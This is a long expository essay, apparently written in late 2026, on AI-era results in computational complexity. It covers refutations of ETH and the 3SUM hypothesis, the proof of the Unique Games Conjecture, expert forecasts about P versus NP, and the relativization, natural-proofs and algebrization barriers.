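| Anthropic's as improved by Majdoddin, as many clauses as variables | best known algorithms | about 2⁴²⁰ clauses |
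| Anthropic's as improved by Majdoddin, any 3SAT formula | best known algorithms | about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, or about 2²⁶⁶, so nobody could write down any of these formulas. A tighter analysis won't change this much, because Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

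A hardness assumption can be false even if every instance anyone will ever meet takes as long to solve as before. For example, ETH and its refutation are both claims about what happens as n grows without limit.

The refutation also doesn't give faster algorithms for every problem in NP. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow points out that it doesn't improve on the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which take about 2ⁿ steps, because the reduction to 3SAT creates too many variables. Getting an exponent that grows more slowly than n for every problem in NP would require solving 3SAT in only 2^(n^(o(1))) steps.

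### Reductions that now spread fast algorithms

For decades, theorists used reductions between 3SUM or APSP and other problems to argue that those other problems were hard. The reductions that go from another problem to 3SUM or APSP now give faster algorithms for that problem.

Many problems are equivalent to APSP, with reductions going both ways. Examples are finding the second-shortest route between two points, finding the block of a matrix with the largest sum, and finding the lowest-weight sequence of edits that turns one tree-shaped structure into another, which biologists use to compare RNA molecules. All of them now have algorithms with exponents below 3. Packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit also becomes slightly faster when its capacity is large.

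The reduction from 3SUM to finding three points on a line goes only one way. A faster algorithm for 3SUM therefore doesn't give a faster one for the points problem, which would need a reduction in the opposite direction. But once the 3SUM assumption fails, the reduction no longer gives any reason to think that the points problem needs quadratic time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list whether it does as an open question, and there are many more like it. Fortnow makes the same point about ETH and SETH, whose consequences may be true even if the assumptions are false.

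The hardness of some problems can rest on a different assumption instead. The new algorithms only handle clauses of a fixed length, but the reduction from kSAT to orthogonal vectors makes one vector entry per clause, so it works for clauses of any length. An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in N^1.9 steps, times a polynomial in the length of the vectors, would therefore still beat every known algorithm for formulas with unrestricted clauses. According to Brunner and colleagues, the hypothesis that no such improvement is possible is still open.

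The unconditional lower bounds for 3SUM and APSP in restricted models also still hold. Methods that only test the signs of linear expressions in three of the input numbers need order n² tests for 3SUM. By 2019, though, theorists had proved that order n(log n)² tests are enough if each test can involve six numbers. For APSP, any fixed sequence of steps that only adds route lengths and takes the smaller of two needs n³ operations. The new algorithms avoid both restrictions by taking remainders or sorting the numbers into blocks, and then multiplying matrices of whole numbers. As with parity and shallow circuits, the lower bounds turned out to reflect the limits of the restricted methods.

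### Rebuilding on the Satisfiability Hypothesis

Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) from 1990. An algorithm that solved 3SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute SH. The October algorithms don't refute it, because the exponent in their running time, n log log n/√log n, eventually exceeds n^0.99 and every other n^c with c < 1.

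Their method works for any reduction from 3SAT if we know how the reduction changes the size of the instance. If it turns a formula with s variables and clauses in total into an instance of size about sᵇ, then SH rules out algorithms that solve instances of size N in 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) steps, for every ε > 0. Their table covers about twenty problems, including these three.

| Problem | Size the reduction produces | Running time ETH ruled out | Running time SH rules out |
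|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Set on n points | order s | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(O(n^(1−ε))) |
| Shortest round trip through n points in space | order s^(3/2) | 2^(o(n^(2/3))) | 2^(O(n^(2/3−ε))) |
| k × k Clique | order s/log s | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(O(k^(1−ε))) |

For Independent Set, the new lower bound is only slightly weaker than the old one. ETH rules out an algorithm that takes 2^(n/log n) steps and SH doesn't, but both rule out one that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps.

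The round trip is a version of the travelling salesman problem with points in three-dimensional space. A formula of size s corresponds to n = s^(3/2) points, so s = n^(2/3), which gives the exponent in the table. SH again loses only an arbitrarily small power.

The loss is more serious for k × k Clique. The input is a graph with k rows of k points each, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. Trying every choice takes kᵏ = 2^(k log k) steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could improve on this by more than a constant factor in the exponent. An algorithm that took 2^(O(k)) steps would make it possible to solve 3SAT in 2^(O(s/log s)) steps, which is consistent with SH. For 1,024 rows, the exponent would fall from 10,240 to a constant times 1,024. SH is too weak to separate exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor,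 and many of the most precise results about ETH depended on that separation.

Researchers have proposed ways to recover these results too. Stefan Szeider suggests assuming the old lower bound for k × k Clique. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, assumes that no algorithm can find k mutual friends among n people in F(k) × nᶜ steps, where F is a computable function and the exponent c is the same for every k. This standard assumption follows from Szeider's, and Molter uses it to recover several of the old exponents in full for algorithms that meet an extra technical condition.

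Brunner and colleagues object to a WIRED headline that called decades of research "irrelevant", and they have a good case for most of the bounds in their table. But the main evidence for SH is that nobody has found an algorithm that refutes it, and the same was true of ETH until October. SH is safer than ETH because it is a weaker assumption, and Brunner and colleagues also list even weaker ones in case SH fails.

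### The Unique Games Conjecture becomes a theorem

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson wrote the next day that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. By then a computer had checked a formal version of the proof, but hardly anyone understood it. Quanta Magazine reported in *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) that rumours of an AI proof had already led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own.

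The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A random division cuts half of the links on average. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a polynomial-time algorithm that is guaranteed to cut, on average, at least 87.8% as many links as the best possible division.

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 16/17 of the maximum, or about 941 links in this example. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives this as the best result that didn't need the Unique Games Conjecture. An algorithm that guaranteed 900 links was therefore still conceivable. The conjecture ruled out any improvement on the Goemans-Williamson factor, and that result now depends only on P ≠ NP. For vertex cover, the best method comes within a factor of 2 of the minimum, and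 earlier proofs that assumed only P ≠ NP had ruled out only factors below √2, or about 1.41.

P ≠ NP had already been enough to show that some approximation problems are hard. If each clause of a 3SAT formula has three different variables, random values satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) cites Johan Håstad's proof that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard. It also lists several results that needed the Unique Games Conjecture, including the exact approximation limits for Max-Cut and for satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible.

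### How confident experts had been

Gasarch has polled theorists about P versus NP three times. The share who thought P ≠ NP rose from 61 percent in 2002 to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. The question is still open, so we can't yet say whether the majority was right or had good reason to become more confident.

Ryan Williams gave more detailed forecasts in his 2019 essay "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity", putting the probability of P ≠ NP at 80 percent, ETH at 70 percent and SETH at only 25 percent. Williams, whose lower bound for ACC0 had started from a faster satisfiability algorithm, was right to doubt SETH at a time when many theorems relied on it. His 70 percent for ETH turned out too high, but even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on three in ten of the claims they rate at 70 percent.

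In 2016, Fortnow predicted on the blog Computational Complexity that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture soon. The prediction held for more than ten years, and then one of the two turned out to be false and the other true.

Gasarch's views are the most informative, because he wrote them down before the refutations but did not publish them then. On 1 November he posted a two-year-old draft on Computational Complexity explaining why he believed P ≠ NP, ETH and the hypotheses about 3SUM and APSP. All four had survived many attempts to refute them, but only P ≠ NP also had the support of the Cook–Levin theorem. He regretted that the other three had no similar theorem and doubted that one was possible, but he still believed them and described all three as widely believed.

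After the refutations, Gasarch scored himself one out of four, counting the Unique Games Conjecture as the one that had gone well. He suggested new conjectures with exponents of 1.5 for 3SUM and 2.5 for APSP, though an AI might eventually beat the 3SUM exponent.

Many experts expected the matrix multiplication exponent to be 2, which would have made the problem easier than it is. Most complexity theorists correctly believed that VP ≠ VNP. Experts were therefore not simply too inclined to believe in hardness.

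### What decades of failure show

Failure to find a fast algorithm is strong evidence of hardness only if researchers would probably have found one had it existed. Suppose we start out thinking a fast algorithm is as likely to exist as not, and that if one existed, researchers would have had a 90 percent chance of finding it by now. Their failure should then make us about 91 percent confident that there isn't one. If their chance was only 50 percent, we should be about 67 percent confident.

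For 3SUM, that chance was evidently not as high as people had assumed. The algorithm needed no new mathematical theory. The matrix identity behind Claude's version dates from 1981, and the counting method in the simpler version had appeared in 2010, in a paper by Björklund, Husfeldt, Kaski and Koivisto about a different problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same general approach with other identities, and it hadn't worked. They recall that many researchers regarded one version of the underlying triangle problem as among the most reliably hard problems in the field. Claude's algorithm solves a version with one small group of points, and most of the known reductions needed only slight changes to produce that version.

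The number of people who have tried is also a poor measure of how much they have ruled out. Researchers learn from the same papers and tend to give up on the same ideas, so a hundred failures may amount to only a few independent attempts. In this case, most people used fast matrix multiplication as a ready-made tool, and few had succeeded by changing the algorithms themselves. An obstacle that seems fundamental may also be specific to one approach. Alman and Vassilevska Williams attributed the lack of progress on kSUM beyond k = 3 to a lack of suitable reductions from the problem to itself. Within weeks, Chan and colleagues got around this for odd k by using sets instead of matrices.

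Decades of failure to find a faster algorithm can make large, easily found improvements unlikely, but they are very little evidence against a small improvement that is hard to find. If someone could easily have reduced the exponent for 3SUM to 1.5, they probably would have done so, and neither people nor AI models have managed it. The 3SUM hypothesis, however, ruled out every exponent below 2, so reducing the exponent by 0.0008 was enough to refute it.

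Alman and Vassilevska Williams defend the field by saying that its hypotheses "were made to be tested". A theorist can learn from an assumption's consequences without believing it, and Ryan Williams worked with SETH for years while thinking it probably false. The reductions also allowed one new algorithm for multiplying thin matrices to speed up dozens of other problems. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't justify the confidence many people had in the hypotheses. If a hypothesis exists to be tested, a theorem that relies on it should not persuade anyone to give up looking for an algorithm.

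Refuting ETH would be some evidence for P = NP, because P = NP implies that ETH is false. Williams's estimates illustrate how strong this evidence could be. He gave 80 percent to P ≠ NP and 70 percent to ETH. Since ETH implies P ≠ NP, the remaining 10 percent covers cases where P ≠ NP but ETH is false. He gave ETH a 30 percent chance of being false, so if we rule out ETH and leave his other estimates alone, the probability of P ≠ NP falls to 10/30, or about 33 percent.

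That figure is almost certainly too low. Williams's estimates were rough, and small changes to them would change the result a lot. A probability of 65 percent for ETH, for example, would give 43 percent. The calculation also doesn't account for how ETH failed. The new 3SAT algorithms are barely faster than exponential and do not refute SH, so they are very far from polynomial time.

P ≠ NP also has evidence that ETH and the 3SUM hypothesis never had. The Cook–Levin theorem makes every failed attempt to solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time count in its favour, whatever field or method the attempt came from. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems would also break all ordinary public-key cryptography, which many people have had strong reasons to attack. Gasarch made this distinction between P ≠ NP and his other beliefs two years before the others failed, so he didn't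 invent it to rescue the one that was left. The evidence for P ≠ NP still consists largely of failed attempts, but they are more varied than those for ETH, and refuting P ≠ NP would have required a much larger improvement.

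## Why proof techniques fail on P versus NP

P ≠ NP survived the refutations of 2026, but nobody has proved it. Complexity theorists can partly explain this failure with barriers, theorems showing that no proof of a certain style can settle a given question. Three barriers apply to P versus NP. The first dates from 1975, when theorists had little besides diagonalization to work with. They found each of the other two after developing techniques that the existing barriers did not cover.

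### Relativization

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. Formally, it is a set X of strings. A program with oracle X can write down any string and learn in one step whether it is in X. P^X is the class of problems that programs with oracle X can solve in polynomial time. NP^X is the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that such programs can check in polynomial time.

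Many arguments about programs still work if we give every program the same oracle. For example, the machine D from the time hierarchy theorem runs a program for a limited time and reverses its answer. If the program queries the oracle, D can make the same query and pass on the reply. The rest of the proof stays the same, so for any oracle X, some problem solvable in exponential time with X is not in P^X. Theorists say that an argument relativizes if it still works with any oracle.

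Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, built one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. The first oracle, A, can be any PSPACE-complete problem. A program without an oracle can solve any problem in NP^A with a polynomial amount of memory, by trying every possible proof in turn and reusing the same memory each time. Whenever the checker would query A, the program computes the answer itself, which also takes only polynomial memory. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, so a program with the oracle can solve any instance by translating it in polynomial time into a single query to A, which shows that P^A = NP^A.

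They also built an oracle of this kind from scratch. It contains the string for (i, x, n) exactly when the i-th checker, using this same oracle, accepts some proof for x in fewer than n steps. Although the oracle is defined in terms of itself, each answer depends only on shorter strings, because the string encodes n as n zeros and the checker can't write down a question that long in fewer than n steps.

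The second oracle, B, is a set of strings that are hard to find. The problem is to decide, given n zeros as input, whether B contains any string of length n. This problem is in NP^B because any such string serves as a proof, and one query to B confirms it.

To keep the problem out of P^B, Baker and colleagues went through all polynomial-time programs one by one and chose part of B to make each one fail. Suppose the next program takes at most n³ steps. On an input of ten zeros, it can look up at most 1,000 of the 1,024 strings of length 10. We run it and answer no each time it looks up one of them. If it answers that B contains a string of length 10, we leave them all out. If it answers that B doesn't, we put in one of the strings it didn't look up. For the following program, we choose a length too great for any earlier program to have looked up, so the earlier programs still fail. A program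 with a higher polynomial limit needs a longer input. The argument is the same as the one about face-down cards, because a program can find a string in B only by trying strings.

If every step in a proof of P ≠ NP relativizes, the same steps would prove that P^A ≠ NP^A, which is false, so the proof must contain a mistake. A relativizing proof of P = NP must also contain a mistake, because it would prove that P^B = NP^B, which is false too. A correct proof in either direction has to use some fact about computation that can become false when we add an oracle. Baker and colleagues concluded that ordinary diagonalization was unlikely to be enough to prove P ≠ NP, and that nobody was likely to find a general method for simulating NP computations in polynomial time. They thought studying specific, natural problems was more promising.

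The result depends on how a program accesses its oracle. In another model, the strings of X are written in order on a tape, and a program has to read along the tape to find them. Paul Morris pointed out that in this model, P = NP would imply P^X = NP^X for every X. Finding an X for which P^X ≠ NP^X in this model would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

### How interactive proofs escaped relativization

In the early 1990s, several researchers proved theorems that are false relative to some oracles, so their proofs can't relativize. The best known is IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which an all-powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true yes answer by exchanging messages with it. The checker's random choices make it very unlikely to accept a false yes answer. *Algebrization* (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2008) explains that the new technique was arithmetization, which turns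 a logical formula into a polynomial and then evaluates the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1.

For example, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Suppose a prover claims that the formula has three satisfying assignments, so the polynomial's four values should add up to 3. In a protocol due to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, the prover first adds the polynomials for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the sum, x + 1. The checker confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3, and then picks a random number for x, say 5. This makes x + 1 equal to 6. The prover then sends the original polynomial with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. The checker confirms that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 5 and 1, add up to 6, and picks a random number for y, say 7, which gives −23. The checker then puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the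 original polynomial and also gets −23.

A prover who claimed four satisfying assignments would have to send a line other than x + 1. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so after the checker picks x at random, the prover almost certainly has another false sum to defend. This continues until the last step, which the checker carries out alone. Longer formulas give polynomials of higher degree, but different ones still agree at only a few points. With n variables the conversation takes n rounds, although there are 2ⁿ assignments.

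The last step fails when an oracle is added. If the formula included queries to an oracle, the checker would need the oracle's value at x = 5 and y = 7, but an ordinary oracle is defined only on strings of bits.

### Natural proofs

After 1975 many theorists turned from programs to circuits, where their combinatorial arguments could avoid relativization. In *Natural Proofs*, first presented in 1994, Razborov and Rudich (1999) found a different limitation that applied to every known lower bound for circuits with NOT gates.

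A common plan for proving P ≠ NP is to define a measure of how irregular a function's outputs are, show that small circuits can compute only functions with low irregularity, and show that satisfiability has high irregularity. Such a proof would also show that every other function with high irregularity is hard.

We can write any yes-or-no function of n bits as a truth table, which is the list of its 2ⁿ outputs. Razborov and Rudich call a lower-bound proof natural if it uses a property of functions that meets three conditions, perhaps after some adjustment:

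- The property is useful if functions that have it need circuits larger than any polynomial in n.
- It is constructive if an algorithm can tell from the truth table whether a function has it, in time polynomial in the table's length, 2ⁿ.
- It is large if a random function has it with probability at least 1/2^(cn), for some constant c.

The proof that small shallow circuits can't compute parity is natural, if "useful" is defined relative to those circuits. The proof uses the property that a function stays non-constant however most of its inputs are fixed. Parity has this property because flipping any free bit flips the answer. Small shallow circuits don't, because some setting of most inputs makes their output constant.

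Suppose a Boolean function has 20 inputs and we fix ten of them. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten and 1,024 ways to set them, so an algorithm can check all 189 million cases against the truth table. In each case a random function is constant with probability 1 in 2¹⁰²³, so nearly every function has the property of being constant in none of them.

A natural proof against general circuits would break pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function is selected with a random key and has a small circuit, but no efficient test can tell it from a truly random function. Razborov and Rudich use a standard construction that starts from a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches k random bits into 2k bits that look random. To evaluate the function on an n-bit input, we start with the key and apply G once for each input bit, keeping the left half of G's output if the bit is 0 and the right half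 if it is 1. The first bit of the final string is the function's value.

The natural property gives a test that tells functions generated from a key apart from truly random ones. The test checks whether a function's truth table has the property. A function generated from a key never has it, because the function has small circuits and the property is useful. A truly random function has it with probability at least 2^(−cn), because the property is large. The check takes time polynomial in 2ⁿ, because the property is constructive.

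The same test also breaks G itself. The applications of G form a tree with 2ⁿ − 1 branching points. If we replace G's outputs with truly random bits, one branching point at a time, we gradually turn a pseudorandom function into a random one. The test behaves differently on these two functions, so its behavior must change at one or more of the replacements. At such a replacement, the test distinguishes a single output of G from random bits.

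A test that takes 2ⁿ steps or more can still be a serious attack, because the key can be far longer than the input. If the key length k is n⁴, the circuits are still polynomial in n. For n = 100, the key has 100 million bits, so trying every key takes 2^100,000,000 steps, while the test takes a fixed power of 2¹⁰⁰. With higher powers than n⁴, the attack takes only 2^(k^ε) steps, for any ε > 0 we choose. The attack works on every generator, so a proof that hard problems exist would weaken the problems that cryptographers rely on being hard.

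This makes the natural proofs barrier a conditional result. It assumes that for some ε > 0, some generator resists every attack that takes 2^(k^ε) steps, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Razborov and Rudich found it plausible because the known factoring algorithms are slow enough to be consistent with it. The refutation of ETH doesn't refute this assumption. Finding a generator's key is an NP problem, so a 3SAT algorithm that took 2^(n^(o(1))) steps would break every generator, but the October algorithms are much slower than that. If the assumption is false, a natural proof of P ≠ NP might still exist.

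Razborov and Rudich also proved unconditionally that no natural proof can show that the discrete logarithm problem needs exponential-size circuits. The problem is to find the exponent x given gˣ modulo a prime. It is as hard on average as it is in the worst case, so if it needed such circuits, we could use it to build a strong pseudorandom generator. A natural proof of the bound would give us a way to break that generator, which would contradict the bound.

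### Whether a proof can avoid being natural

Razborov and Rudich show why it is hard to avoid largeness by using a property special to the function in question. Many proofs use a measure of complexity that is at most 1 for a single variable or its negation, and at most the sum of two functions' measures for their AND or OR. If such a measure equals t for even one function, it is at least t/4 for a quarter of all functions.

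To see why, pick a random function g. We can write f as "(g, and g agrees with f) or (not g, and g differs from f)". This combines four functions: g, its negation, the function that is true where g agrees with f, and the function that is true where g differs from f. Each, taken alone, is a uniformly random function. If more than three quarters of all functions had measure below t/4, some choice of g would put all four below t/4. The measure of f would then be below t, which contradicts the assumption that it is at least t.

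Razborov and Rudich had no similar theorem for constructivity, only the experience that known proofs used properties that are easy to check in this sense. Shannon's counting argument probably isn't constructive. It uses the property "has no small circuits", which is useful and large, but if strong generators exist, no large property that implies it can be constructive. The argument shows that most functions are hard without helping us recognise one.

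Diagonalization avoids the natural proofs barrier, which applies only to proofs that rely on a "large" property, meaning one shared by a sizable fraction of all functions. A diagonalization proof shows that a problem is hard because the program D that defines it is built to give a different answer from every faster program on some input. A random function isn't built this way, so the property isn't large. But diagonalization still relativizes, so neither it nor natural proofs could settle P versus NP alone.

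### Algebrization

By 2008 theorists had got round both barriers at once by combining diagonalization, which avoids the natural proofs barrier, with arithmetization, which avoids the relativization barrier. Harry Buhrman, Lance Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf had used this combination to prove that the class MA_EXP does not have polynomial-size circuits. MA_EXP contains the problems whose yes answers have exponentially long proofs that a randomized checker can verify in exponential time. Aaronson and Wigderson then showed that more work along these lines could not prove P ≠ NP.

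They did this by giving programs a stronger kind of oracle, an extension of an ordinary oracle A. The extension is a polynomial of low degree that agrees with A on every string of bits. If A computes "x or y" on two bits, one extension is x + y − xy, and a program can ask for its value at x = 5 and y = 7. This supplies what the checker in the interactive proof was missing. A theorem that compares two classes algebrizes if it stays true for every A and every extension of A when one class gets A and the other gets the extension. The extension goes to the class that has to be powerful for the theorem to hold.

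IP = PSPACE and the circuit lower bound for MA_EXP both algebrize, but P ≠ NP doesn't. If A is PSPACE-complete, it has an extension that is also PSPACE-complete. NP with the extension as an oracle is then no stronger than P with A as an oracle, because both equal PSPACE. So arithmetization and diagonalization together can't prove P ≠ NP.

Ruling out an algebrizing proof of P = NP is harder, because querying an extension can reveal information that is hard to get from the oracle itself. If the extension has degree at most 1 in each variable, one query at the point where every variable is ½ is enough to compute how many strings of length n the oracle contains. For example, the extension of "x or y" is x + y − xy, which equals ¾ at that point. Multiplying by 4, the number of possible inputs, gives 3, the number of satisfying assignments. A program could use this count to tell whether B contained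 a string of length n. Aaronson and Wigderson therefore used extensions of degree 2 in each variable, which they could adjust to keep the string hidden.

A second method uses the communication problem in which Alice and Bob want to know whether their sets overlap. Alice gets the oracle's answers for strings that begin with 0, and Bob gets those for strings that begin with 1. If the oracle's extension has degree at most 1 in each variable, its value at any point combines one number that Alice can compute with one that Bob can compute, so they can work out each value by exchanging a few bits.

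The problem here is to decide whether the oracle contains both 0y and 1y for some string y of length n − 1. If a program could decide this with few questions, Alice and Bob could use it to decide with few bits whether their sets have an item in common. The sets come from a list of 2ⁿ⁻¹ items, so Alice and Bob need on the order of 2ⁿ bits, even if they are allowed to be wrong sometimes. The program therefore needs exponentially many questions. But a program can check a proposed y with two questions, so the problem is in NP with the ordinary oracle.

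The barrier also applies to more modest goals than P ≠ NP. Aaronson and Wigderson showed that an algebrizing proof can't establish that some problem in NP needs circuits of more than linear size, or that NEXP lacks polynomial-size circuits. Algebrizing techniques had already shown that the slightly larger class MA_EXP lacks polynomial-size circuits, so the barrier is very close to the limit of what those techniques had proved. Results by Chen, Hu and Ren (2026) suggest that for a class similar to MA_EXP, algebrizing proofs can't give lower bounds beyond "half-exponential" circuit size, meaning a function that becomes exponential when applied twice.

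Williams's 2011 proof that ACC0 does not contain NEXP avoids the algebrization barrier because it depends on a fast algorithm that exploits what the gates of an ACC0 circuit do. The algorithm could not exploit gates that query an arbitrary oracle, and access to a low-degree extension of the oracle wouldn't help in general.

### Whether the VP ≠ VNP proofs broke a barrier

For years, there was no barrier result specific to lower bounds for the permanent. Aaronson's *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought* complained that complexity theorists could at least explain why they hadn't proved P ≠ NP, but not why they hadn't shown that the permanent needs large arithmetic circuits.

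Forbes, Shpilka and Volk (2018), in *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Lower Bounds for Algebraic Circuits*, proposed a framework for such a barrier. An algebraically natural proof replaces the property of truth tables with a polynomial test on the coefficients of other polynomials. The test must have small circuits itself, and it must be zero for every polynomial with small circuits and nonzero for the target polynomial. The discriminant from school algebra is a simple example. For ax² + bx + c it is b² − 4ac, which is zero whenever the polynomial is the square of a linear one. For x² + 3x + 1 it is 5, so this polynomial is not such a square. The test automatically satisfies the largeness condition, because any nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point.

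The framework covers nearly all the techniques known in 2018, but Forbes and colleagues said there was no concrete evidence that it was a real barrier to strong bounds for general arithmetic circuits. For Boolean circuits the evidence comes from cryptography, and it was unclear whether arithmetic circuits could produce polynomials that look random in the right way. Later results are mixed. Efficient tests exist for the polynomials in VP whose coefficients are small whole numbers, but if the permanent is exponentially hard, no efficient test works against all of VNP over the rational numbers. That result doesn't rule out a test against VP, which is all that a proof of VP ≠ VNP would need. The bounds of November 2026 also fall far short of exponential, so they don't prove the hardness that the result assumes.

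The VP ≠ VNP proofs therefore didn't overturn a theorem, because nobody had proved that algebraically natural proofs must fail on this question. It is less clear whether the new proofs are themselves algebraically natural. The rank argument in Anthropic's proof resembles the arguments that the framework covers, because a matrix has rank at least r exactly when some choice of r rows and r columns gives a block with a nonzero determinant, and determinants have small circuits. The diagonalization in the other proof does not obviously provide a similar test.

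Aaronson expects the diagonalization to get both companies' proofs past the natural proofs barrier. He also suspects that the proofs evade some arithmetic version of relativization, but he wrote the day after their release that he didn't yet know how to explain this. If someone extracts an efficient test from the proofs, the proposed barrier won't block separating VP from VNP. Even if nobody can, a different proof might still provide such a test.

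### What a barrier shows

A barrier limits a style of proof, but it doesn't show whether the statement is true. The relativization barrier applies to proofs of P = NP as well as proofs of P ≠ NP, so it isn't evidence for either. IP = PSPACE faced the same kind of barrier and turned out to be true. A barrier also doesn't show that the computational problem is hard. The natural proofs barrier concerns how hard it is for mathematicians to prove that 3SAT needs large circuits, and 3SAT could still have small ones. Likewise, a theorem that blocked one family of alignment methods would leave other methods open.

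Barriers are mostly useful for saving theorists work. A plan for proving P ≠ NP can't work as it stands if every step would still hold after adding an oracle or an algebraic extension of one. It also can't work as it stands if it relies on a natural property, at least if strong pseudorandom generators exist.

Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that theorists would really like to prove that all known techniques together are not enough to resolve P versus NP. He thinks ten years of failure by AI systems probably wouldn't be enough to conclude this, because AI may not find every connection between the parts of mathematics in that time, and companies may lose interest in trying.

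A barrier rules out only the proofs that fit its definition, whereas an independence result for P versus NP would rule out every proof from the usual axioms of mathematics, in either direction. A statement is independent of a set of axioms if it can be neither proved nor refuted from them. The usual axioms are those of set theory, known as ZFC. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. Razborov and Rudich suggested that independence from ZFC might be the ultimate demonstration that P versus NP is hard to settle, but nobody has proved that the question is independent.

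Some independence results are known for much weaker axioms. Razborov showed that in certain restricted theories of arithmetic, any proof that general circuits must be larger than polynomial could be turned into a natural proof. If strong pseudorandom generators exist, those theories can't prove such a bound. But ordinary mathematics uses far stronger axioms, so this doesn't suggest that P versus NP is independent of ZFC. Even if it were, it would still be either true or false that some program solves 3SAT in polynomial time.

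### Whether a proof is near

Theorists disagreed sharply in late 2026 about how soon someone would prove P ≠ NP. On 3 December, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Gasarch, that he believed P ≠ NP but would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and that he would be happy to be wrong about either. He doubts he will see a proof mainly because nobody understands computation well enough to show that every efficient algorithm fails. He compared using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon, because there is too much to do on the way. He had already written on the blog that the proof of VP ≠ VNP was a major step but gave no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation.

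Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. The evening before, he had learned of OpenAI's lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform. He had always expected the matrix multiplication bound to be not much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. If he was right, P ≠ NP should now be within reach. He gave no date, and a day earlier he had written that nobody knew whether the proof would come the next day or in a year.

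His confidence that P ≠ NP changed much less. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation of ETH, and he raised it to 96 after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

A reader named Patrick replied to Fortnow that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so to be confident that AI will fail, Fortnow would need to be confident that people would fail for centuries. Patrick also compared P ≠ NP to the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Ruling out every possible arrangement must once have seemed hopeless, but mathematicians eventually did it. This is a good objection to how far ahead Fortnow's forecast extends. The lack of a promising approach is a reason not to expect a proof next month, but it is weak evidence about what researchers and AI systems will find over several decades.

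A different weakness in Aaronson's optimism is that the new lower bounds are all for arithmetic circuits. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) quotes researchers who were also cautious about how widely the techniques would apply. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the VP ≠ VNP proofs went far beyond what mathematicians could do before, but that finding out where their tools apply would take further study. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP would still need new methods.

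A more modest result, a proof that some problem in NP needs more than linearly many Boolean gates, would be an early sign that Aaronson is right. Nobody has proved this yet, and even that proof would have to get around algebrization. If AI systems produce one soon, Fortnow's forecast will look much less likely to hold.

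## Why a single task differs from a family of instances

Proving P ≠ NP is a single task, and complexity theory has no direct way to measure how hard it is. Lower bounds concern problems with infinitely many instances, and they depend on the requirement that one method solve every instance correctly. If there is only one question, a trivial program can answer it.

### The constant-time objection

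In the technical sense, the question of whether P equals NP takes constant time to answer. One program prints "yes" and another prints "no". Both stop after a few steps, and one of them is correct, although nobody knows which. Asking for a proof as well barely changes this, because if a proof with a million symbols exists, some program contains it and prints it in about a million steps.

A program can answer any finite number of questions by looking them up in a stored table, as Stockmeyer and Meyer point out in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*. This is why the exponential bound for generalized chess gives no bound for chess on the ordinary board.

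Such programs are no use to anyone who doesn't already know the answers. The hard part is finding the right program, and running time doesn't include that work. For a single question, all of the work can go into writing the program. The omission matters much less for an infinite family, because a finite program can't store infinitely many answers and has to compute most of them.

The lower bound for a million face-down cards also holds only because the method has to work for every arrangement. If the queen in one particular pile is in place 731,204, a method that starts there needs one look. To get a useful bound for a single case, we have to count something other than time or account for what the searcher knows.

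### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

One alternative is to count the size of the program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, gives the example of the pattern 000101 repeated a million times, which has six million bits but can be printed by a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs with fewer than n − 10 bits, so they can print fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings with n bits.

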